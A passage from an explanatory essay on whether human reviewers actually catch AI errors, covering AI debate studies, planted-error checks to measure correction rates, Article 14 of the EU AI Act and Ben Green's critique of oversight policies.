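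*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate more helpful than one-sided advice, in this case for judging claims about COVID-19. People who already held mainstream beliefs gained most, which is less encouraging because they needed correction least.

Other tests found smaller benefits. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants saw an argument for each answer before they questioned the AI. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall. At Google DeepMind, fact-checkers who saw a case for "accurate" and a case for "inaccurate" performed about as well as those with no help. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored both cases.

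Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI would solve the problem of volume, but it does not work reliably either. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Planted errors as a routine check

An organisation that depends on human review needs to know its reviewers' correction rate, which it cannot learn from the edit rate. It could measure the correction rate by planting errors in a small share of the AI's findings. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

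Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors and 140 real ones in the same period. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were roughly 200 of them and the reviewers missed about 60. Color Health could have planted errors in this way to estimate how many wrong facts its physician had approved. Wrong edits are easier to measure because a second expert only has to check the findings that the first one changed.

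Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers correct them. If reviewers correct 70 of 100 planted errors, the true correction rate is probably between 60% and 78%. If they correct 14 of 20, it could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which is too wide a range to tell a good review process from a poor one.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since they would find something wrong more often. At an AI error rate of 0.5%, planting five errors in every 1,000 findings would double the number that reviewers encounter. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, and obvious ones would inflate the measured correction rate. The software must also remove every planted error before it can affect a patient or borrower. Testing on past cases avoids this risk, but reviewers may then know that their answers won't affect anyone.

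### Should the law require human review?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

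These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they call for. Green argues that the policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto the person who was supposed to catch them. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

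Much of the evidence on correction supports Green. Awareness of automation bias seems to protect people only weakly, since flawed recommendations lowered scores even among the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to evaluate AI output.

There is also a risk of blaming the wrong person. Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British post offices. The software was not AI, but the Post Office trusted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

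Defenders of human review reply that correcting errors is only one of its purposes. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, draws on a list of nine roles that a person can play in an automated process. A loan officer can explain a refusal, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility for the decision or keep the process running when the software fails. The study adds the role of handling special cases the software was not designed for. The officer may also have soft information that the model lacks.

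These are good reasons to involve a person, and some of them hold even if the person catches few errors. But a signature alone is not enough, because an officer cannot explain a decision without understanding it, and should not be held responsible without the time and authority to change it. Züger and colleagues cite a European Court of Justice ruling on Schufa, a German credit bureau, under which a decision counts as automated if it "draws strongly" on the software's output, even when a person formally makes it. Adding someone to approve every score would therefore not free a lender from the restrictions on automated decisions.

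The other roles also do not fully answer Green's objection to Article 14, because the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If reviewers miss most of the dangerous errors, their other contributions will not achieve that aim. The article requires "effective" oversight but does not set a correction rate or require anyone to measure one.

Technical standards could fill this gap. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists delays in writing the standards as one reason for postponing the rules. By then, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. A standard on human oversight could require developers to test typical users with planted errors and publish the correction and wrong-edit rates. It could also require hospitals and banks to repeat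 the test with their own staff, and to rerun it whenever the AI changes.
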